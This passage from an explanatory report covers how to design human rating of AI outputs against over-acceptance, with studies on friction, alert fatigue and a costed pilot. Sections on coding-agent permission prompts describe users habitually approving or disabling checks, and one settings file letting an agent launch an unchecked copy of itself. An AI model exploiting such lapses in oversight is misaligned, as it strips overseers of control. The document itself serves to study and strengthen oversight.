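The first two are the most promising, and a team can combine them. For the lease, the notice could read: "After this batch, a reviewer will pick two answers you accepted and two you rejected. They will ask which passage you relied on and whether it supports your final rating. Changing your first answer will not count against you, and the conversation will not affect your pay." The notice should appear before the first item, and the reviewer should hear the rater's explanation before giving a verdict.

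Separating the conversation from pay is a judgment call. Tying the review to pay might make raters take it more seriously, but it would also give them more reason to defend a mistake, and teams can already use gold items to reward accuracy. The notice should also sound like an ordinary part of the job. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* argues that experiments have given too little attention to what people infer from a demand for accountability about how their evaluators see them. An experienced rater who suddenly has to explain her work may conclude that the team distrusts her.

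The team then has to hold the reviews it announces, because raters who never hear from the promised reviewer will presumably stop believing the notice. Almog hosted every call personally. To test the wording, the team can promise everyone a short call but tell only half of the raters that the call will cover their evidence. This separates the effect of expecting questions about evidence from the effect of expecting to meet someone. The test should run for several weeks because, as Wilkins notes, nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

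### Signs of defensive rating

A defensive rater gives the verdict that will be easiest to justify, even if she believes another is right. This is easiest to detect when the form asks for both a verdict and a probability. If she gives an answer a 90% chance of being right and then rejects it, she is probably protecting herself, unless the guidelines call for a very high standard of proof.

Gold items can reveal the same habit across a whole team. After the notice appears, raters reject more wrong outputs and more correct ones, while their sensitivity does not change. On a numerical scale, ratings may instead cluster near the middle. Tetlock and colleagues considered this possibility for people who don't know their audience's views, since a middling position limits how sharply anyone can disagree. Raters may also answer "I don't know" more often on items they used to answer correctly.

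In a solve-first workflow, defensive raters stop correcting their first answers even when the model is right, so their relative AI reliance falls. Their written reasons may get longer and list only points that support their answer, without citing a passage that could settle the question. Conforming raters shift their ratings towards a reviewer's known preferences after the first meeting, including on gold items where the reviewer is wrong. A team can check for conformity by assigning reviewers to raters at random and comparing verdicts on the same items across reviewers.

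## What added friction costs and how people get around it

Every wait, written reason or review takes paid time. The cost of a fixed wait is the easiest to calculate. If a team adds a 30-second wait to each of 10,000 items, with one rater per item and wages of $20 an hour, the raters wait for a total of about 83 hours, which costs about $1,667.

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes it prevents. The table is based on the assumptions that over-acceptance falls by 16 percentage points, as it did with the forcing designs in Buçinca's meal experiment, and that under-acceptance rises by five points, a figure chosen for illustration.

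| | 5% of outputs are wrong | 25% of outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs in the batch | 500 | 2,500 |
| Wrong acceptances avoided | 80 | 400 |
| Cost of waiting per wrong acceptance avoided | $21 | $4 |
| Extra correct outputs rejected | 475 | 375 |

The wait costs the same for a weak model and a good one, but a good model makes fewer mistakes for raters to catch. An avoided mistake is worth $21 if it keeps a wrong drug dose from a patient, but probably not if it only corrects one example among millions in a training set. The 16-point figure averages three forcing designs, so the wait alone may have a different effect. If that effect is half as large, each avoided mistake costs twice as much. But $1,667 overstates the cost if raters use the wait for reading they would have done anyway.

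Counting only raters' wages omits the cost of rejecting correct outputs. If a second reviewer on the same wage spends two minutes on each of the 475 correct outputs rejected in the first column, that adds about $317, or $4 for every wrong acceptance avoided. Without this review, the team discards those correct outputs.

Raters who earn a fixed amount per item lose pay when they have to wait. At 25 cents an item and 45 seconds each, a rater makes $20 an hour. A 30-second wait on each item cuts that to $12 unless the team raises the rate, so she has a reason to do something else during the wait, or to leave. Dropout can also spoil a test of the wait. If impatient raters quit the version with the wait but stay in the one without it, accuracy may look better with the wait because of who is left. The team should report how many people left each group.

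The effect of fatigue is harder to measure. Extra steps may tire raters and make them less careful by the end of a shift. A team can check for this by comparing the share of planted errors that raters catch early and late in the shift.

### Six kinds of friction in a chatbot

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) measured the downsides of several kinds of friction for users. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power and universal basic income. They wrote one with an ordinary chatbot, one with no AI, and the other six with chatbots that had the following restrictions.

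| Friction | What the writer had to deal with |
|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Prompts had to be at least 20 words long, and replies were about half the length of the prompt at most |
| User Echo | The writer had to draft a tentative answer before the chatbot replied |
| Hold Reveal | The reply was readable only while the writer held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys |
| Timer Lockout | The writer had to slide a timer to see the reply for 15 seconds at a time, and could not copy it |
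| Less is More | Each reply was one sentence long |
| Elenchus | The chatbot replied only with questions |

All six kinds of friction raised participants' workload ratings and took longer than the ordinary chatbot. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot. Think Multiplier added 3.41 minutes and Elenchus added 2.96. Every kind of friction also took longer on average than writing without AI, and many felt like more work. One participant said of Timer Lockout, "I just wrote it myself." A rater can't do that, because her job is to read the output.

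The extra work also made participants feel more strongly that the text was their own. When they later tried to reproduce their paragraphs from memory, they scored 0.38 out of 1 for those written with the ordinary chatbot, about 0.78 for those written with Elenchus and 0.88 for those written alone. User Echo, the friction most like solve-first, raised frustration the least but was the only one that did not significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that people who had contributed an idea could still adopt the chatbot's finished prose without reading it carefully. A rater who has typed "60 days" might likewise skim the model's answer. The experiment contained no planted errors, so it can't show whether any of these frictions reduces over-acceptance.

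Participants objected most when the effort seemed disproportionate or pointless. One complained of having to supply 100 words to get 50 back. The same person found that when Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal took the text away, dealing with its absence distracted them from writing. A form that hides the model's answer while a rater is comparing it with a lease would probably distract the rater in the same way.

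Some participants got around Think Multiplier's rules. One added long strings of repeated letters to ordinary requests, and another kept pasting the chatbot's earlier text into new prompts. Both tricks lengthened the prompt, which allowed a longer reply, without requiring any thought. The researchers had already built in a check against repeated text. A minimum length for written reasons on a rating form encourages the same padding, and Tao's students often gave shallow reasons even without a minimum.

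Other adaptations were closer to what the designers wanted, so a change in behaviour after a team adds friction is not always evasion. People using Less is More sent about six prompts per paragraph instead of two, and some asked for a thesis, then a claim, then the evidence for it.

### What paid workers do during a wait

*Now Check Your Input* (Gould, Cox and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a short wait makes people check their own typing. In a laboratory, 32 students copied six-digit numbers. The button to confirm each number stayed inactive for a set time while they saw a message to check it. In some trials, the software secretly swapped two of the digits. The students corrected 34% of these planted errors with no wait, 62% with a three-second wait and 65% with a six-second wait.

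The researchers then gave the task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with waits of up to 10 seconds, and analysed the results of 195 people. Longer waits still reduced missed errors, but wait length accounted for only about 3% of the variation in errors, compared with 13% in the laboratory. Nearly half the workers (91) switched to another window during at least one wait, and 26 of them did so ten times or more.

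Longer waits led to more switching. The researchers' model predicts about two switches per worker over 80 numbers with a three-second wait and about ten with a nine-second wait. These figures can't simply be extended to the 30-second wait discussed above, because nobody in the experiment had to wait that long. A rater working on a lease also has more to do than a worker with a six-digit number. The software could detect only switches on the computer, so actual distraction was probably higher.

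At least half of these workers strongly agreed that they had used the wait to check their input. Many also found the wait frustrating, especially when it was long. Raters' own reports of how they use a wait are much weaker evidence than records of what they do.

Three of the Mechanical Turk workers and one student in the laboratory found that they could enter a single digit, move to the checking stage and type the rest there, so they spent time meant for checking on typing.

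Crowdworkers routinely switch between tasks. In *Diminished control in crowdsourcing*, workers switched to something else every five minutes on average. They switched less often when the software detected this and encouraged them to stay focused. Williams, Mark and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 full-time Mechanical Turk workers and found that the scripts and browser extensions they relied on made it easier to switch tasks and do several at once. A worker with three paid jobs open can use a 30-second wait on one to earn money on another.

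### Handing the work to a chatbot

Raters can get around solve-first and written-reason requirements by having a chatbot produce the text in seconds. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text. The share could be lower for rating, because summarising suits chatbots unusually well. But chatbots have improved a great deal since 2023 and can now rate an answer as easily as write one.

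According to a second-hand account of internal Scale AI documents on the website AllMind, the data company's contractors submitted text generated by ChatGPT while working on Google's Gemini between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale AI denies the reported inaccuracies. Even if the account is right, it does not show how common the practice was or whether added friction contributed to it.

Planted errors may not expose a rater who gets her first answer from a chatbot, since a good chatbot could catch more of them than she would. But the team loses an independent judgment. If the model under review gives the tenant the answer "30 days" because it misinterpreted the landlord's clause, a similar chatbot may make the same error, and the rater's first answer will then appear to confirm it.

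The obvious signs of chatbot use are pasted text and reasons from different raters that share the same phrasing. A rater who reads the chatbot's verdict in another window and clicks "accept" leaves almost no trace. Another clue is first answers that repeat the model's mistakes more often than unaided raters' answers do.

### Alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have used this kind of friction daily for years. Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact, and the doctor must then change the order or override the alert. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

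An override can be the right decision, because doctors often have good reasons to prescribe the combination. Inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so the total override rate is a poor measure of how often doctors were careless. Their stated reasons don't help much either, because "will monitor", one of the most common, could be given for almost any alert. Only five of the studies looked at clinical outcomes.

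A high override rate can still do harm. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter. This is habituation, in which people respond less to a prompt because they have seen it so many times.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask for permission first, so the user has to judge an output much as a rater does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

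Most of the commands are safe, so careful users would approve nearly all of them too. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for its work. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than danger, but the contrast suggests that people push back more when they can understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run any code in that file.

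People who use these agents admit to clicking without reading. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users said they read the prompts carefully. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them it was measuring over-acceptance. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

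The decline looks like habituation or fatigue. However, Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so people who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early. It also does not report how many safe commands the testers refused, so we cannot calculate how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing the prompts with its automated checker. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is very low.

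### Habit or earned trust

People may also approve more outputs because the model has earned their trust. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their time and 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient.

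Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. But reviewers use comments to ask for changes, so anyone who approves more code will tend to comment less, however carefully they read it. The agents were also updated during the period, and the study didn't directly measure the quality of their code. Yu and colleagues found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and not with the calendar date, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two are hard to separate.

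Planted errors would help show why an approval rate has risen. If raters still catch the same share of them, the model has probably improved. If they catch a smaller share, the raters are checking less carefully.

### Switching the step off

Many users of coding agents have turned off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point disabled permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command.

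Users seem to skip approvals more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let an AI agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority of internal users of the company's Codex agent had allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file gave the agent standing permission to start another copy of itself with the checks off.

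These users had little reason to keep reading the prompts. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 720 of every 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval, and an automated reviewer checking them instead approved 713. If those approvals were correct, about 99% of the prompts would have interrupted users over harmless actions.

Disabling the prompts also removes whatever protection they gave. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of file damage by agents. In 80 of them, users had let every action through, some to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how risky it is to let every action through.

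### Telling the responses apart in the data

Dislike, evasion, habituation and disabling each need a different fix, and a drop in accuracy alone does not show which one is occurring. The patterns in the middle column are partly inferred from how each response works.

| Response | What the logs are likely to show | Who has shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike: people resent the step but do it | Complaints, poor ratings and perhaps more people leaving, with normal accuracy among those who stay | Crowd workers checking their typing, and ordinary chatbot users |
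| Evasion: people meet the rule without doing the work | Window switches during waits, and padded or pasted text, often from the first day | Crowd workers copying numbers or writing summaries, and a few chatbot users |
| Habituation: people stop noticing the step | Quicker answers and fewer planted errors caught as the number of prompts grows | Paid testers of a coding agent, and possibly open-source code reviewers |
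| Disabling: people remove the step | A changed setting or a broad permission, after which the prompts stop | Users of coding agents, including staff at an AI company |

None of the experiments behind the table involved people whose job was to rate language-model answers. The paid testers come closest, since they had to accept or reject a model's proposals, but they did not think their job was rating.

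A rating form should record how long an item was on screen and in use, not how long it was open, because elapsed time can include time when nobody is reviewing. In the study of code reviewers, the median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the number of comments fell, most likely because submissions waited longer in a queue.

### Whether raters are different

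A rating team has more control over its workers than a software company has over its users. Raters can't turn off a required wait in a settings menu. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that professionals may be more willing to tolerate friction in high-stakes fields such as healthcare and law, while consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort.

Making a step compulsory should mostly stop raters from disabling it, but only if the team enforces it properly. A browser script can skip a timer that runs only on the rater's own computer, so the server has to refuse answers that arrive too early. Raters can still evade a compulsory step, as nearly half of Gould's workers did by looking at something else during a wait they had no option to skip.

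Professionals heed some alerts more than others. Doctors override about four in five drug-interaction alerts, even though a mistake could injure a patient, so high stakes alone do not make people heed a prompt. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings for patients whose genes make them slow to break down a group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. Clinicians overrode 882 of these 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 40% in both 2020 and 2024 and slightly lower in between, so there is no sign that clinicians as a group were learning to ignore the alerts.

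The pattern of overrides also looks more like judgment than habit. Clinicians overrode 30% of alerts for patients with the slowest metabolism and 39% for those whose metabolism was less impaired. They overrode 60% of alerts when the records showed that the patient had already had one of these painkillers, and 4% (37 of 949) otherwise. The override rate also varied by specialty, from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology, perhaps because rheumatologists see many patients who have taken such drugs for years.

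The hospitals and alerts differ in too many ways to compare 37% and 80% directly. Still, the figures support a narrower version of Riva's point, which is that professionals pay attention to a prompt when it usually contains information relevant to the case. A doctor who reviews medical answers for a living might likewise stop to think about a question that appears only on answers with an unusual dose.

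## Choosing interventions for a given rating task

A question about an unusual dose helps a doctor because she knows what a normal dose is. It would do little for a rater who can neither work out the right dose nor look it up. A team choosing an intervention should therefore start with what its raters can do. It can find out by testing a sample of items:

1. Can the rater solve the item? Some raters answer without seeing the model's answer, and the team scores them.
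2. If not, can the rater at least check the model's answer? Other raters get the answer, the source and as much time as they want, and the team counts the known errors they catch.
3. How often is the model wrong? Experts check a random sample of ordinary outputs.

The table gives a first choice for each combination. Whether errors count as common depends on the intervention, because each has its own break-even share of correct outputs.

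| Rater can | Model's errors | First choice | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the item | Common | Solve-first on every item | It can double the time on short items, and raters may cling to their first answers |
| Solve the item | Rare | Solve-first on selected items, planted errors among the rest | The selection misses errors the model makes confidently |
| Only check it | Common | A question that sends the rater to the evidence, on every item | Raters may copy a passage without weighing it |
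| Only check it | Rare | The same question on selected items, planted errors among the rest | Raters may read the question as a warning |
| Do neither | Common | An expert, or a better model | Experts are scarce and expensive |
| Do neither | Rare | Accept the answer and have experts audit a random sample | Errors outside the sample go through |

Pay and accountability prompts belong in the first four rows. They make most sense when raters catch errors in the untimed test but miss similar ones in ordinary work, which suggests that the raters are able to check outputs but aren't doing so.

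The design that wins a published comparison is hard to transfer to another rating task. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six designs on 108 people choosing meals suited to diabetes. Each person answered 20 questions three times: alone, after seeing an AI's suggestion, and again with one of the designs. Accuracy rose significantly with text explanations and with a display of the AI's confidence. It did not rise significantly with visual explanations, AI-generated questions or a request to rate one's own confidence, and a chart of past performance gave a borderline result. Each design had only 18 people, and no group answered a third time without a design, so part of any gain may have come from seeing the question again. The confidence display did well in this study but failed to protect the fact-checkers studied by Jain and colleagues.

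The change between the first two answers is more useful to a rating team. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people abandoned 94 (46%) of the 203 answers they had got right alone. A rater may therefore solve an item and still give up the correct answer, which is a reason for a solve-first form to ask for evidence when the two answers differ.

### When the model is right more often than the rater

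Suppose raters get 80% of a set of questions right and the model gets 96% right. If their mistakes are unrelated and they never give the same wrong answer, they will disagree on about 23% of the questions, and the model will be right in about 83% of those cases. A rater who always trusted her own answer would lower accuracy from 96% to 80%. Interventions that make raters generally more suspicious push them toward trusting their own answers in this way.

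*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested the effect of giving people a second opinion alongside a model's suggestions. In the first experiment, 428 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw suggestions from a model that was right about 15 of the reviews, and three of the four groups also saw another worker's judgment. In the group whose second opinions agreed with the model most often, over-acceptance fell by 12 percentage points and under-acceptance rose by 6. Accuracy did not change significantly in any group.

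At those rates, a second opinion raises accuracy only if the model is right less than about two thirds of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about four points, assuming people reacted the same way.

The median participant finished the job in 176 seconds, or about nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words, so most participants cannot have read the reviews in full. Lu and colleagues suggest that people treated disagreement as a sign of how good the model was overall, without working out who was right about each review. In a second experiment with 516 people, it made no significant difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI.

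In a third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could press a button to see the second opinion. Just over a third of them used it at least once. Among the 31 users whose second opinions usually agreed with the model, over-acceptance was 47%, compared with 61% among matched people without the button, and under-acceptance did not rise significantly. But these 31 had chosen to ask for help, so they may have differed from the comparison group in ways that matching on traits such as age and education did not remove. Across everyone who had the button, under-acceptance rose and the fall in over-acceptance was not significant.

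People who know less than the model can gain a lot by following it. In the question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people alone answered slightly more than a third of the questions correctly, and people working with AIs answered 81.7% correctly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result for people reviewing default judgments, which courts enter when a defendant does not respond. The reviewers accepted some wrong recommendations but gained more from the correct ones than they lost.

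That helps people who need an answer more than it helps teams that hire raters to find the model's mistakes. To catch those mistakes, raters need knowledge or evidence that the model lacked. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a stronger AI can make a person's decisions less accurate when the two rely on largely the same evidence and the person counts the AI's view as separate confirmation. Raters are therefore likely to add more by consulting a second source than by rereading the passage the model used.

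Disagreement between a rater and the model can also trigger a second review instead of counting as a rejection. Berger and colleagues had a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person broke ties. When the AI was right, this was 10.4 points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. Tiebreakers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time, whereas people shown correct advice that contradicted their own judgment adopted it about half as often. When the AI was wrong, the two methods were about equally accurate. Independent judgment with a tiebreaker therefore reduces unnecessary rejection of good outputs, but there is no sign that it catches more bad ones.

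### Putting friction only where it is needed

Targeted friction adds a step to only some items. *When Direct Manipulation Becomes a Guess* (2026) proposes more friction when an AI is uncertain, the consequences are serious or the action is hard to reverse. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) would require friction in high-stakes work and forbid it when the stakes are low or a person has no time to intervene. Neither paper tests its proposal.

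Targeting interventions by the model's confidence works if low confidence marks likely errors and raters do better than the model on those items. Both were true in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, where the majority view of several unaided raters beat the AI by 71.3% to 60.5% on the sentences where the AI was least confident.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested choosing between the AI's answer and the human's by confidence, using questions on science, long documents, factual claims and deception. This raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. Neither of the conditions needed for a larger gain held well. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was about as confident when wrong as when right. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so even perfect selection could not have added more than about nine points.

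Adding an extra step only to low-confidence answers does not help raters catch confident errors. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 40 of them with low confidence, and raters normally accept 60% of wrong answers in both groups. If the extra step halves that rate for the 40 low-confidence answers, raters catch 12 more errors but still accept 48, of which 36 are confident errors. The team can measure this problem by also adding the step to a random share of confident answers.

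Interventions can be targeted by stakes rather than by the model's confidence. For example, a form can ask an extra question whenever an answer contains a drug dose or a legal deadline, so the question also reaches confident errors in those answers. But someone has to list the triggers in advance, and the extra question may not work even when the stakes are high. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of an AI's recommendations. This may be partly because nobody can check such a forecast when it is made.

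A team can also add a review step for items on which raters disagree. This requires at least two ratings per item, and raters must give them without seeing each other's answers or the same suggested judgment. Even independent raters can all miss a plausible error, in which case the item won't be sent for review.

Designers can also target friction at particular raters. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave 316 people logic puzzles about choosing medicines for fictional aliens. Some saw timers that urged them to finish each puzzle within a minute. The table shows how often people followed suggestions that were wrong or second-best.

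| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 41% | 59% |
| Solve-first | 36% | 44% |

The difference between the two rows was significant only with the timer. In that condition, solve-first took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41, and accuracy was not significantly better. In an earlier experiment, people who had worked under a timer kept about the same pace after it disappeared, so starting new raters on a tight quota may be unwise.

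People who over-accepted a lot in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. With the timer, solve-first raised this group's accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%, while it only slowed the others down. Swaroop and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be tested again. If it holds, a team could use planted errors to identify the raters who accept too much, and ask only them to solve hard items first.

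### Letting software choose the support

Software can also learn from past decisions which kind of help to show. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) recorded how 142 people chose between two exercise programmes for a fictional person. Each question came with no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. An algorithm then learned which of these led to the most correct answers in each situation.

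In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those who received the support the algorithm selected were more accurate than those who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first, people high in need for cognition reached 75%, compared with 71.4% for the AI alone. The algorithm improved accuracy largely by withholding help when the AI was wrong. This was possible only because the researchers gave it data on whether the AI was right on each question, and a team with that information would not need raters. Real software would have to rely on the model's confidence, so these gains are closer to an upper limit than to what a team could expect.

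Two simpler designs had weaknesses in the same study. People low in need for cognition opened help behind a button 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. They also over-accepted more when they saw only an explanation than when they also saw the recommendation. Hiding a recommendation may therefore do little to reduce over-acceptance if the explanation still supports it.

Li and colleagues built a system that chose which comments on an AI's recommendation to show people, without being told whether the AI was right. Participants predicted a person's income or a defendant's chance of reoffending. They saw the AI's recommendation and GPT-4's comments on how each detail of the case might have led to it. Showing all the comments, or random ones in turn, did not help. The system instead estimated the best answer by combining the AI's recommendation with a prediction of what the person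 would decide alone, then chose comments likely to move the person towards that answer.

Over-acceptance fell in both tasks, and people saw about three comments per case instead of nearly five. Accuracy was higher on the income task than when people saw only the recommendation, but it did not rise significantly on the reoffending task. Li and colleagues warn that the same method could steer people towards unfair decisions. A rating team has another reason for caution, because a rating steered by software is no longer an independent check. If the software's estimate is better than the raters' judgment, the team could record the estimate directly and give the raters other items.

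### A worked project: 5,000 science answers

The figures in this example are invented for illustration, apart from two test results credited to their source.

A company wants to publish 5,000 model-written answers to science questions on a revision website, and expects a similar batch every month. Raters earn $20 an hour and subject experts earn $60. An expert needs six minutes per answer, so having experts check everything would cost $30,000. Instead, raters will check most answers, and experts will check the ones raters reject. Catching an additional wrong answer is worth $60 to the company after paying the expert, and each wrongly rejected answer costs it $6 of expert time.

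Experts first check a random sample of 500 answers and find 50 wrong. Raters then work on the same questions. Some answer them without seeing the model's answer, and others check the model's answer against a reference text with no time limit. The table applies the results to the remaining 4,500 answers.

| Type of question | Answers | Wrong | Raters right alone | Errors caught with unlimited time |
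|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine facts and short calculations | 2,250 | 90 (4%) | 80% | 85% |
| Questions that the reference text settles | 1,800 | 216 (12%) | 40% | 75% |
| Specialist questions | 450 | 144 (32%) | 15% | 35% |

The low figure for specialist questions is realistic. Xu and colleagues found that individual online participants got 38% right on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and under 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, which is even harder.

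Raters can't solve the specialist questions or check answers to them well, so all 450 go to experts. This costs $2,700, or about $19 per wrong answer if the experts find every one.

Raters can check answers to **reference questions** but usually can't solve the questions themselves. Before accepting or rejecting the model's answer, they copy the sentence or equation that settles the question and say whether it supports that answer.

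Raters can solve most routine questions, but the model is right more often than they are, so adding friction to every answer would mostly produce false alarms. The company uses solve-first on the 450 answers where the model is least confident and on a random tenth of the other 1,800. The 450 contain half of the 90 errors. If the rater's answer differs from the model's, a second rater answers without seeing either. An expert gets the question only if the second rater's answer also differs from the model's.

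About 40 of the 90 wrong answers will be on questions that don't get the solve-first step. Extending the step to all the routine questions would cost about $1,060 more, including the second raters. If that caught ten more errors, the company would be paying over $100 for each, well above the $60 it is willing to pay.

#### The pilot

The pilot covers the reference questions, which contain the most errors that raters could catch. The company randomly assigns 40 raters to each of three arms:

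- Present form: the rater sees the question, the reference text and the model's answer, then accepts or rejects it.
- Delayed reveal: the rater sees the question and reference text for 45 seconds before the answer appears.
- Evidence question: the rater copies the deciding passage before giving a verdict, which takes about 45 seconds longer than the present form.

The second arm tests whether extra time alone is enough. Pay and accountability notices are the same in all three arms, so they cannot cause a difference between them.

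Each rater judges 16 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. The wrong answers come from a pool of 48, half with real errors from the experts' sample and half with planted errors of the same kinds. Allowing for some differences between raters, the pilot can estimate a change in over-acceptance to within about 10 points and a change in under-acceptance to within about 5. The pilot costs roughly $2,400.

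On a monthly batch of 1,800 reference questions, each point off over-acceptance catches about two more wrong answers, worth $130. Each point added to under-acceptance sends about 16 more correct answers to experts, costing $95. The extra 45 seconds cost $450. If over-acceptance falls by d points and under-acceptance rises by u, the monthly gain in dollars is

130d − 95u − 450

The pilot would barely pay for itself on a single batch. Even a 20-point fall with no extra rejections would be worth only $2,150. The company runs the pilot because it expects to use the result every month.

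It fixes these rules before collecting any data:

| Intervention | Keep it if | Drop it if |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence question | Over-acceptance falls by more than 10 points and the monthly gain is positive | The monthly gain is negative, or the wait comes within 5 points of it on over-acceptance and passes its own test |
| 45-second wait | It meets the same two conditions and comes within 5 points of the evidence question | The monthly gain is negative, or the question does clearly better |
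| Solve-first on selected routine answers | It catches at least eight more errors per batch than the present form | It catches fewer than four more |

If a result falls between "keep" and "drop", the company collects more data. The solve-first step needs to catch roughly eight extra errors to be worthwhile.

Suppose the pilot gives these results:

| | Over-acceptance | Under-acceptance | Monthly gain |
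|---|---|---|---|
| Present form | 60% | 6% | – |
| 45-second wait | 53% | 8% | $270 |
| Evidence question | 42% | 8% | $1,700 |

The company keeps the evidence question, which would catch about 39 more wrong answers a month and send about 32 more correct ones to experts. Sensitivity rises from 1.3 to 1.6, so raters have become better at recognising errors as well as more willing to reject answers. The company drops the wait, whose effect is within the margin of error and much smaller than the question's.

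The company will test the solve-first step during the first three batches instead of running a separate pilot. A random half of the low-confidence routine answers will keep the present form, and the rest will use the solve-first form. Experts will review every answer rejected under either form, so the company will learn how many real errors each one caught. Three batches will contain only about 67 wrong answers per form, so a result near the threshold would call for a longer test.

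#### After launch

Some raters will try to get around the evidence question. Software can check that the copied text appears in the reference and that raters don't paste the same sentence under unrelated answers. An expert reads 20 passages a week to check their relevance, which software can't do. For solve-first, the company watches for first answers that are rushed, far below the 80% accuracy raters reached alone, or unusually likely to contain the same mistakes as the model's.

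Each rater also still gets planted errors and correct gold items. If the share of planted errors caught drops by 10 percentage points and stays down for two months, the company rewords the question or asks it less often. The correct items show whether raters have come to treat an extra step as a warning of an error.

Experts also audit 200 accepted answers from each batch, chosen at random regardless of the model's confidence. They should find about seven wrong ones, so the audit can detect a sharp rise in wrong acceptances but not a small one. It can also uncover confident errors that no trigger caught. If several involve wrong units, the company can ask raters to verify the units in every answer that contains a measurement.
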